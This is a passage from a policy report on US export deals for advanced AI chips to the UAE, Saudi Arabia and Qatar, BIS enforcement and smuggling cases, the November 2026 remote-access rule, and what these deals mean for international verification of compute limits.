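- A chip that moves from an approved company to an unapproved one inside the UAE needs a licence.
- Exporters must keep records, normally for five years, and file export data with the government for some shipments.

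Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to continue their full checks on end use, restricted parties and sanctions. These checks mostly happen before or at shipment. They can show which company received a chip, but nobody has to report afterwards how that company uses it.

The July rule removes the licence application and the conditions BIS could attach to it. It sets no physical-security standards for approved recipients and requires no reports on chip use. Unlike the H200 rule, it also requires no list of remote users. The conditions of the November 2025 approval presumably still apply to the chips G42 bought under it, but the July rule does not extend them to later purchases. Unpublished terms in the government agreement may supply some of the missing conditions.

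BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods that the rule covers. One approval can cover tens of thousands of chips, so even this reduction could mean a large loss of information. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to monitor trade. With no licence to review, the officer will depend more on export filings, exporters' records and what the UAE chooses to share.

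BIS also still has some influence over G42, because it can ask for better reporting when the approval expires. No such expiry date applies to the government agencies or the American companies. The agencies matter most to an outside verifier, since the defence ministry can now receive chips without a licence and states are least likely to admit inspectors to military sites.

### The Qatar deal

On 23 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce announced a deal with Qatar under which it will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Three days before the announcement, Donald Trump had made a statement against American companies building data centres abroad.

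The announcement does not make clear who will own those data centres. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes them as owned by American companies, while the Commerce Department mentions only their operators. If a Qatari company builds and owns the data centres, the deal may be compatible with Trump's statement. A verifier would then need the owner's consent to enter them and the operator's records to learn how the chips were being used.

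The announcement is slightly more specific about security than the one for G42 and Humain. The requirements cover physical access, remote access and Know Your Customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. The department does not mention audits, reporting intervals or a right of entry. It says it "has agreed to authorize" the exports, which suggests that formal authorisations are still to come, and BIS could write detailed conditions into those.

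### The four arrangements compared

| | UAE framework, May 2025 | G42 and Humain, November 2025 | UAE rule, July 2026 | Qatar, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | No official chip number; 1 GW, later 5 GW; 500,000 chips a year in press reports | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each | No limit | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |
| Owner and operator | G42 builds; American companies help to operate | G42 and Humain buy the chips; operators not named | UAE agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | QAI gets up to 100,000; American companies operate sites with up to 200,000 |
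| Security terms | "Robust US security standards"; customer checks | "Rigorous", without details | Approved recipients only; bans on certain uses and users | Physical access, remote access and customer checks |
| Reporting duties | Joint working group reviews progress | Companies must report; content unknown | Exporters keep records and file some export data | Not stated |
| Inspection rights | Audits, according to the UAE's ambassador; no details | Not stated; BIS monitors compliance | None in the rule; BIS officer in the UAE | Not stated; BIS monitors compliance |
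| Who receives the data | The two governments, through the working group | BIS; also American partners if G42's pilot works | Exporters hold the records; the US government receives filings | Probably BIS; not stated |
| Unpublished | Joint commitments, chip numbers, audit terms | The security and reporting requirements | Any side agreements with approved recipients | Chip models, yearly amounts, detailed requirements |

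In each case, any information goes to the supplier state or its companies. No published terms provide for sharing it with an international body or a third government.

The quantities are easier to judge when converted into training runs. Under the earlier assumptions, one Blackwell-class chip does about 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days.

| Chips | Whose | FLOP in 90 days | Equivalent runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
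|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | G42 or Humain | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | QAI | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 |
| 200,000 | American-operated sites in Qatar | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 16 |
| 300,000 | Qatar in total | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 23 |
| 500,000 | One year of the reported UAE plan | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 39 |

Even the smallest of these amounts matters to a verifier. If the largest training runs grew from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 by doubling every six months, they would have reached about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. G42 or Humain could do a run of that size in under two months with 35,000 chips, but only if it used all of them for training. The Abu Dhabi campus is meant largely to answer requests from customers in the region, and the published terms do not require anyone to show how much of the chips' time goes to training.

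The units are also ambiguous. In Nvidia's large server racks, a GB300 module contains two Blackwell chips and a CPU. If the Commerce Department counted modules instead of single chips, each company's allowance would double to about 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days.

Qatar's allowance is more ambiguous because the announcement sets it as a number of "advanced chips" without naming a model. If the 300,000 chips were as fast as Blackwell chips, they would provide about 750,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.7% of the estimated world stock of 20.2 million. If Qatar instead bought chips in 2028 that were three times as fast as Blackwell, the same number would provide 2.25 million H100-equivalents. The approvals for G42 and Humain avoid this problem by stating the limit in equivalents of a specific chip model.

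### A general rule that did not survive

In March 2026 the Commerce Department had a draft rule that would have set out some of these terms in advance. For larger orders, it would have required assurances from the buyer's government and visits by American officials. The department then withdrew the draft.

The visits were the most useful part for verification. They would have let American officials compare a company's reports with the chips in its data halls, and buyers would have known before ordering that they would have to accept visits. The assurances would have made the host government responsible as well as the company. BIS can still ask for visits and assurances in an individual licence or deal, but each buyer can bargain over them, and a government that has seen a neighbour get lighter terms will want the same. If a deal's terms are secret, neither neighbouring governments nor outside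 verifiers can tell whether they are lighter.

### Other exports of compute

The American AI Exports Program may lead to more such deals. A July 2025 executive order required the Commerce Department to set up the program and invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for export. The government can give selected packages support such as loans and guarantees.

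The order requires each proposal to the programme to identify the target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. This information is useful, and a government could publish it without revealing anything about security. Each proposal must also include measures to secure the AI models and systems, and must comply with export controls. The order sets no chip limit and creates no right of inspection. Any duty to report on the chips after delivery would have to come from a licence, a financing contract or a separate agreement with the host state.

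Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israel by 2030. The Wall Street Journal's headline adds this number to Qatar's 300,000, but only the Qatari figure comes from an agreement between governments. Nvidia's announcement describes what its customers intend to buy. It doesn't commit either government to supply or accept the chips, and it gives neither a new right to monitor.

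Chinese exports can be just as hard to classify. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware by 2026, then withdrew the statement within about a day. Malaysia's trade ministry said the government had not developed or endorsed the project, and that no agreement between governments was involved. On that account it was a commercial sale, although a minister had presented it as a national achievement. It was much smaller than any of the Gulf deals.

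The Gulf deals limit how much Chinese hardware their main buyers can use. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations before Microsoft invested, and Humain has promised not to buy any. These commitments also make chips easier to count, because American export records cover only chips subject to American rules. If a Gulf company used both Nvidia and Huawei chips, BIS might have good records of the Nvidia chips but no records of the Huawei ones.

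## How well supplier governments have tracked exported chips

The published terms of the Gulf deals leave most of the monitoring to BIS, so its record with earlier exports is the best evidence of how well it might monitor these chips. Most of that record comes from ordinary commercial sales, and much of it concerns goods other than AI chips.

### From licence to penalty

| Stage | What happens | What the host state has to do |
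|---|---|---|
| Licence | BIS reviews the sale and may attach conditions | Nothing, unless BIS asks its government for assurances |
| Buyer's assurances | The buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what | Nothing |
| Shipment records | Exporters keep records and file data on some shipments | Nothing |
| End-use check | An American official visits the buyer | Cooperate in arranging the visit |
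| Penalty | BIS fines the violator or cuts off its supplies; prosecutors may bring charges | Nothing for a company in the United States; help with evidence and arrests abroad |

The end-use check is the only stage at which an official compares the paperwork with the goods. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), an analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky exports, then notifies the foreign government or the company. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy, arranges the visit with the host government and goes to see the goods.

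The officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or the officer couldn't find the goods. BIS puts companies rated unfavourable or unverified on a watch list, and analysts also nominate the unverified ones for its Unverified List. If a host state obstructs a visit, its companies may therefore find it harder to buy American goods.

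Lawmakers have asked whether China delays these visits. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told a House hearing that he had "not yet seen evidence" of long obstruction, but agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable, the Lokmat Times reported.

The Inspector General counted 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). Checks were more than twice as likely to end without an answer as to find signs of a violation. These checks covered many kinds of goods, so the rates may differ for AI chips.

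BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, so a forbidden 90-day training run would be over long before any penalty. It had closed only seven of the 290 cases on Russia and Belarus that it opened in the audit period.

The fines may also be too low. The maximum is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Suppose a seller makes a 20% profit on illegal sales and pays the maximum fine whenever BIS catches one. Counting only fines, the seller still makes money if BIS catches fewer than one sale in ten. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American prosecutors can reach.

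### Officers, checks and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of all the checks.

BIS had only 12 of these officers in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number at 11 at Peters' hearing. With 11 or 12 officers, each would have done about 140 checks a year, or nearly three a week. One officer often covers several countries, according to the findings in a House bill on Congress.wiki, and dozens of countries have no assigned officer.

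The number of export control officers abroad may have grown since. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. His figure may include other staff.

BIS doesn't give a separate figure for checks on AI chips. The closest measure is for China and Hong Kong, where officers check less than 1% of all exported items each year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). If officers checked a random 1% of shipments, a smuggler who diverted ten would have about a 10% chance of having any of them checked.

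BIS tries to improve those odds by choosing risky shipments to check, but the audit of the Russia checks found it did this poorly. Analysts searched millions of records largely by hand and with spreadsheets. One analyst looked at sales from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most of those interviewed didn't know or use the main guide to choosing targets, and none had prepared a risk assessment for their region. In China and Hong Kong, managers had not made sure officers carried out the open checks the auditors reviewed.

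Kessler blames a lack of resources. The enforcement unit received $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and $122 million in 2026, when it had 299 positions. He asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) puts the whole bureau's budget at $235 million for 2026 and its request for 2027 at $450 million. More money would pay for more visits but wouldn't by itself fix the choice of targets. *Export Controls* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, also called for better workforce planning and information sharing.

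Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the administration, blames its priorities. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she wrote that BIS had made no additions to its Entity List, the main blacklist of foreign companies, between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026. It had added 465 entries in 2023. BIS points out that it added 142 in 2025. Both statements can be true if all 142 were added before 9 October.

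BIS also points to its penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In the largest cases it cites, Cadence paid $95 million over exports of chip-design software and hardware, and Applied Materials agreed in 2026 to pay $252 million over chip-making equipment. Neither case was about AI chips. The totals show that BIS is punishing companies more heavily, but not that it knows more about where AI chips are.

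### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China without authorisation. One of the accused co-founded Super Micro, the American company that made the servers. According to the indictment, the servers went through front companies in South-East Asia. BIS calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If convicted, the defendants face up to 20 years in prison.

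Under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The count includes no one from Megaspeed, whose case has attracted the most attention.

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore. It split off from 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company, in 2023 and spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

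American officials visited the Malaysian site in September 2024 and found some of the chips still in their boxes. They suspected that chips might be going to China but had no firm proof, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a summary of a *New York Times* investigation. The visit illustrates a basic weakness of end-use checks, which is that a boxed chip may be where the buyer said it would be and still leave the next day, with no seal or camera to record it.

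The Commerce and Justice departments published their own account of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

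The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang. Megaspeed says it has fully complied with American export rules. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no Chinese shareholders in the company and no evidence that anyone had smuggled its chips to China.

BIS noticed Megaspeed fairly early, within about a year of the company's founding, but took much longer to act on its suspicion. Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed nine months after the visit in Malaysia, and more than two years after the visit, the public still doesn't know whether Megaspeed broke the law. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings.

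The case also raises doubts about relying on the seller to vet buyers. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 amid press reports of a personal relationship with Alice Huang, and Nvidia has begun an independent investigation into the national security concerns. This does not establish that Nvidia's earlier review of Megaspeed was wrong, but a chipmaker earns money from the customers it is supposed to check, and BIS needed Nvidia's records to follow the sales.

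### How much smuggling goes undetected

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every total is an estimate. Epoch AI puts the number smuggled into China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Under the earlier assumptions, that is enough for 9 to 50 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. According to the Arabic-language *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, the *New York Times* reported that experts put the total at "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips, with no range or method given.

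The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 83,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the price implied by the earlier estimate for replacing 4 million H100s. The real number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts, though newer chips would each count as more than one H100-equivalent. If the allegations are true, this case could account for 29% of all smuggled compute at the low end of Epoch's range, or 5% at the high end.

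The same uncertainty affects any attempt to judge BIS by its cases:

**cases found = cases that exist × share that BIS finds**

Only the number of cases found is public, so a rise could reflect more smuggling or better detection by BIS. Similarly, a country with no known cases may have no smuggling, or BIS may not have looked there. If at least some of the charges hold up in court, the cases do show that large-scale diversion can go on for some time before anyone stops it.

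BIS analysts pick shipments that look suspicious, so the results of their checks can't be applied to exports in general. If BIS also checked a random sample, like those described for data centres, it could estimate what share of exported chips is missing. It would have to treat any chips its officers couldn't reach as missing, because otherwise buyers could lower the estimate by refusing entry.

### Why remote access escaped

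Export controls apply to shipments of goods, but a customer who rents access to a chip receives no goods. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity because the provider ships no "commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

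This meant that a data centre could pass an end-use check while a Chinese company used every chip in it. The officer would find that the number of chips, the building and the owner were all correct. To learn who was using the chips, the officer would have had to ask for the customer list, and renting to a Chinese company was not necessarily illegal anyway.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had partly addressed the renting of chips to Chinese companies. In October 2023 it barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether renting chips to such an entity counted. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to cloud firms that train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of forbidden military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

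Demand moved to China's neighbours. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers was expected to supply a large Chinese technology company.

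### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule explicitly covers renting. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing this much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

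"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, that many H100s could do only about 2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days, so a customer would need to combine about 43 sites of that size to complete it in that time. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that operate as a linked whole, so it should cover such an arrangement if the supplier knows about the links.

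"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't simply avoid asking. Several further duties are meant to make it ask:

- Suppliers must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them.
- If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping.
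- When a supplier ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need one.
- A data centre that starts such a use after delivery must get the licence itself.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) stresses the last of these because it extends the controls to chips already installed. The rule can also apply when someone trains a model on rented chips and then supplies the model to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

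The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. As Johnson reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule doesn't give evidence for each country. Sales to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence, but the supplier must report them, so BIS still gets some information about them.

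Shipments already on their way were also exempt from the new rules if they arrived within 30 days and met certain conditions. The remote-access control exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people. The same chips can train other kinds of model, so BIS can't tell from a customer's name whether the exemption applies. It would need evidence of what the chips compute, which the rule's customer checks don't provide.

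Those checks also put several parties between BIS and the user. The customer reports its ownership to the data centre, the data centre tells the supplier, and the supplier keeps the records. A false answer from the customer could pass through the whole chain. BIS can ask for the records and compare them with other evidence, but that takes work, and its analysts already struggle with shipping data.

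The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority over renting, which suggests it once doubted that existing law was enough. It now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered these services. Morrison Foerster thinks the bureau's claims about past arrangements can be contested.

Some host states may collect better information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Comparing the two would help show whether imported chips are still running in the country, although Malaysia would decide who sees the figures.

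### Evidence from the Gulf

BIS praises the "strong security conditions" in its agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but its account of end-use checks gives only worldwide totals. The totals cover the year ending in September 2025, just before the US approved the first chip exports under those agreements, so they can't show how well BIS has monitored those chips.

In her letter, Warren refers to reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China through the UAE, but she doesn't describe a confirmed diversion of chips supplied under the deals. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the chips are secure, because BIS has published no results from visits to Gulf data centres.

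BIS may be able to track chips better in the Gulf than it has in South-East Asia, where it has had to follow them through many buyers and intermediaries. The Gulf buyers G42 and Humain are large, well-known companies that depend on continued American supplies. If G42 kept its chips in a few buildings and let inspectors choose which ones to check, even a small team could check a random sample of 300.

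Such a count would not reveal remote users. The November rule should help because suppliers must now ask about a data centre's customers, even for licence-free shipments to the UAE. By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, and it was not yet clear how BIS would check the answers in the Gulf.

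## What a bilateral deal changes for an outside verifier

BIS collects its information for the American government. Even if its officers had checked every chip in the Gulf, an international inspectorate or the Chinese government would learn nothing from those checks unless the American government or the host state shared the results. The effect of a supply deal on an outside verifier therefore depends mostly on what the two governments let the verifier see.

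### Records, entry and disclosure

Under a bilateral deal, the supplier government may hold records that would be scattered among several companies after a commercial sale. An outside verifier can then request them from one office, but that office can refuse on behalf of all the companies.

The US government normally withholds export licence records. Its approvals of 879,000 chips for Chinese companies became public in November 2026 because the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them. *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel) reports that the committee used a clause in the Export Control Reform Act that allows disclosure when withholding the information would be "contrary to the national interest". The documents gave quantities for individual buyers, such as 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, so the US government can evidently publish totals by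 buyer. But Congress chose to release these records on its own initiative, and no foreign verifier has a right to ask for the same information about the Gulf.

A deal can also give the supplier access to the data centre. Days after the Gulf announcements of May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* that a good deal should require regular reports to the US government on where the chips are and how the buyer protects them. It should also require American approval before any transfer to another company, help with American investigations, legal guarantees from the host government and "robust verification measures".

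An outside verifier would want much of the same data, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy were judging the deals by American interests, so everything on the list goes to the US government. The US government could obtain all of it without an outside verifier receiving any.

It is not clear how much the United States obtained. Soon after the announcements, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* listed what was still unknown, including what compliance information Washington would receive, who could use the data centres remotely and what the penalties for a violation would be. Later announcements mention reporting, remote access and monitoring, but do not give the terms.

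A deal might also restrict what the host can disclose. A supplier has good reason to keep a site's security arrangements secret, since describing them would help a thief. If the secrecy also covered chip numbers and locations, the host would need the supplier's permission to enter those chips in an international register. None of the published texts contains such a clause, but the full agreements are not public.

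### Two governments, one building

A government can claim authority over a data centre because the building is on its territory or because one of its companies runs it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often these would be different governments, using data on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but those projects account for 48% of the total investment value, a rough measure of compute. For projects with a reported AI purpose, the shares are 27% and 56%.

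The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. American companies run about 75% of the rest. The figures are approximate. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals, and public information on Chinese projects is scarce. Even so, American-run data centres abroad are clearly common.

Richardson and colleagues see this as an opportunity for the United States, because operators could keep records, check AI companies' commitments and enforce rules on chips that have already left the country. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may also be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. Two governments may therefore be able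 to demand the same data centre's records, but an outside verifier cannot demand them from either government.

Each government may also be able to block an inspection. The host controls entry to the building, and the operator's government could forbid the company to show foreigners its technology or records. According to a Lawfare article on data-centre security, American regulators have no jurisdiction over sites overseas. This is consistent with Richardson and colleagues, because Washington can order an American company to produce a log stored in Abu Dhabi but can't send inspectors into the building without the UAE's consent.

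The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that G42 is building and financing Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, while Oracle manages the cloud service and OpenAI oversees training and inference. Inspectors who wanted to count the chips would need permission from G42 and the UAE. To re-run part of a training run, they would need OpenAI's code and weights, which the American government could stop the company from sharing. Humain's planned 500 MW data centre for xAI in Saudi Arabia would raise the same problem. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) describes it as xAI's first data centre outside the United States.

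Just Security mentions a proposal for "data embassies", which would place data in Gulf data centres under American jurisdiction. It was not known whether American officials had adopted the idea. A data embassy would clarify whose law governs the records, but the verifier would still need American consent to see them and the host's consent to enter the building.

### When the supplier would want a violation known

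Whether the supplier wants a violation exposed depends on the kind of violation. If someone moved chips from Abu Dhabi to a Chinese military laboratory, the US government would want to know, and so would most outside verifiers. But if an American company used chips in Abu Dhabi for a training run that a treaty forbade, the US government would have to expose one of its own companies. An outside verifier most needs its own evidence in the second case, because that is when it can rely least on the supplier.

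Washington might also want to deal with diversion quietly, because a bilateral deal could give it reasons not to accuse its partner in public. The UAE has pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to NDTV Profit, and Observer reports that Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion in November 2025. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* says Gulf governments also hope that becoming critical partners to American AI companies will persuade Washington to protect them, though it calls this untested. Brookings describes a related risk that host states could gain leverage over American decisions if American AI companies come to depend on data centres abroad.

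There is no public case of the US government concealing a violation by a Gulf buyer, so this is an argument about incentives. Domestic opponents also make concealment harder. For example, the House committee published approvals that the administration had not released.

### A country with 400,000 chips

Suppose a host state has joined an agreement that forbids unlicensed training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The state has 400,000 Blackwell-class chips. It has entered 100,000 of them in an international register and lets inspectors check those. It received the other 300,000 under a bilateral deal.

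The registered chips are fairly easy to account for. If 1% of them, or 1,000 chips, were missing, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. Those 1,000 chips could do 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, far below the limit.

The other chips could do much more in the same time, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier:

**300,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP**

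This is enough for 23 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 300 times what the 1,000 missing chips could do. Stricter checks on the registered chips would therefore hardly reduce the total uncertainty. The state's declaration may be correct, but it covers only a quarter of the country's compute.

**If the deal's records are closed**, the verifier doesn't know that there are 300,000 chips. An announcement may give a maximum, but the supplier may have delivered fewer. At 2 kW per chip, the sites would draw about 600 MW, which the verifier could try to estimate from satellite images. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the sites might hold 150,000 to 600,000 chips, able to do between 1.2 × 10²⁷ and 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Even the lowest figure is well above the limit.

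If the governments share totals and the verifier believes them, it can rule out the higher figures and subtract these chips from the world's unexplained stock. The chips equal about 750,000 H100-equivalents, which is large compared with the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for worldwide after further tracing. Totals for each site would be more useful, because the verifier could compare them with the site's power and cooling. With serial numbers, it could also recognise a chip from the deal that turned up in another country. But none of this would show what the chips compute, so 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of forbidden training would still be possible.

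**If inspectors can count the chips**, the verifier can test whether any have been diverted. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 12,900 chips, or 4.3% of the 300,000. If that many were missing, about 70 random checks would have a 95% chance of revealing it. With 300 checks, the inspectors would probably notice a gap of 3,000 chips, which could do 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days or 9.5 × 10²⁵ in a year, just under the 10²⁶ limit. Counting would not reveal a forbidden run on the chips still in the building.

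**If inspectors can also check use**, they can re-run parts of the declared work and look for unexplained computing time. But the margin of error grows with the size of the site. On 300,000 chips, an error of five percentage points in estimated utilisation amounts to 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, enough for nearly three forbidden training runs. Limiting the speed of connections between chips could help. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let its technical body set such limits to help distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training.

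| What the governments allow | What the verifier can rule out | Forbidden training still possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| No access to records or sites | Nothing useful about the 300,000 chips | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or up to 4.7 × 10²⁷ if the verifier can't tell how many chips there are |
| Totals | More than 300,000 chips, if the totals are true | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Counting | The removal of 3,000 or more chips, with a 95% chance of detection | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on site |
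| Counting and checks on use | The same removals, and large undeclared runs on site | About 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on site |

Totals are the easiest information to share, but only the checks on use substantially reduce the last column. Those checks need the developer's code and weights, so the parties to the deal also face the conflict between assurance and secrecy.

### Strikes on Gulf data centres

A host may also refuse because data centres can be targets in war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and on 1 March Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf. AFP's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that drones "directly struck" two of its data centres in the UAE and that another strike landed close to one in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted services at several large Emirati banks. According to Tom's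 Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

Computer Weekly's *How geopolitical instability could reshape Gulf datacentre investments and sovereign AI strategies* reports that many data centres in the region openly promoted their locations before the war. A host might now prefer not to disclose them. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that the size and fixed address of a large AI site let an adversary "locate, measure, and degrade" a country's AI capability. A verifier also has to locate and measure the site, and an attacker who obtained the verifier's findings could use them.

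For the largest sites, however, keeping the address secret probably achieves little. On 3 April the Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening Stargate UAE. It went from a blurred satellite view to clear night-vision footage of the campus, and in a caption the Guard said that nothing stayed hidden from Iran, "though hidden by Google". The campus covers about 19 square kilometres, according to The Next Web, and leaving it off an inspectors' register would not make it hard to find.

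The case for secrecy is stronger for customer lists, military use and the layout of power and cooling than for the address of a large campus. Iran justified the Bahrain strike by citing the work it said Amazon did there, and days before the video it had named 18 American technology companies as targets. A register that linked each building to its operator and customers could help an attacker choose which buildings to strike.

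The war also made it harder to watch these sites from outside. Planet Labs, an American satellite company, put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states in March, then extended it to 14 days and made it indefinite on 4 April, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the company told customers the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region, and that the company expected the policy to last until the war ended. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* says the Pentagon declined to comment on whether it had made such a request.

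According to Planet, the US government, which approves the chip exports, also asked companies to withhold satellite images of the places where the chips were going. The restriction would matter less to China, which has its own satellites, than to an international inspectorate or independent researchers. It came while G42 was building the first phase of Stargate UAE, so outsiders may lack some of the construction images that would best show how many chips the halls can hold.

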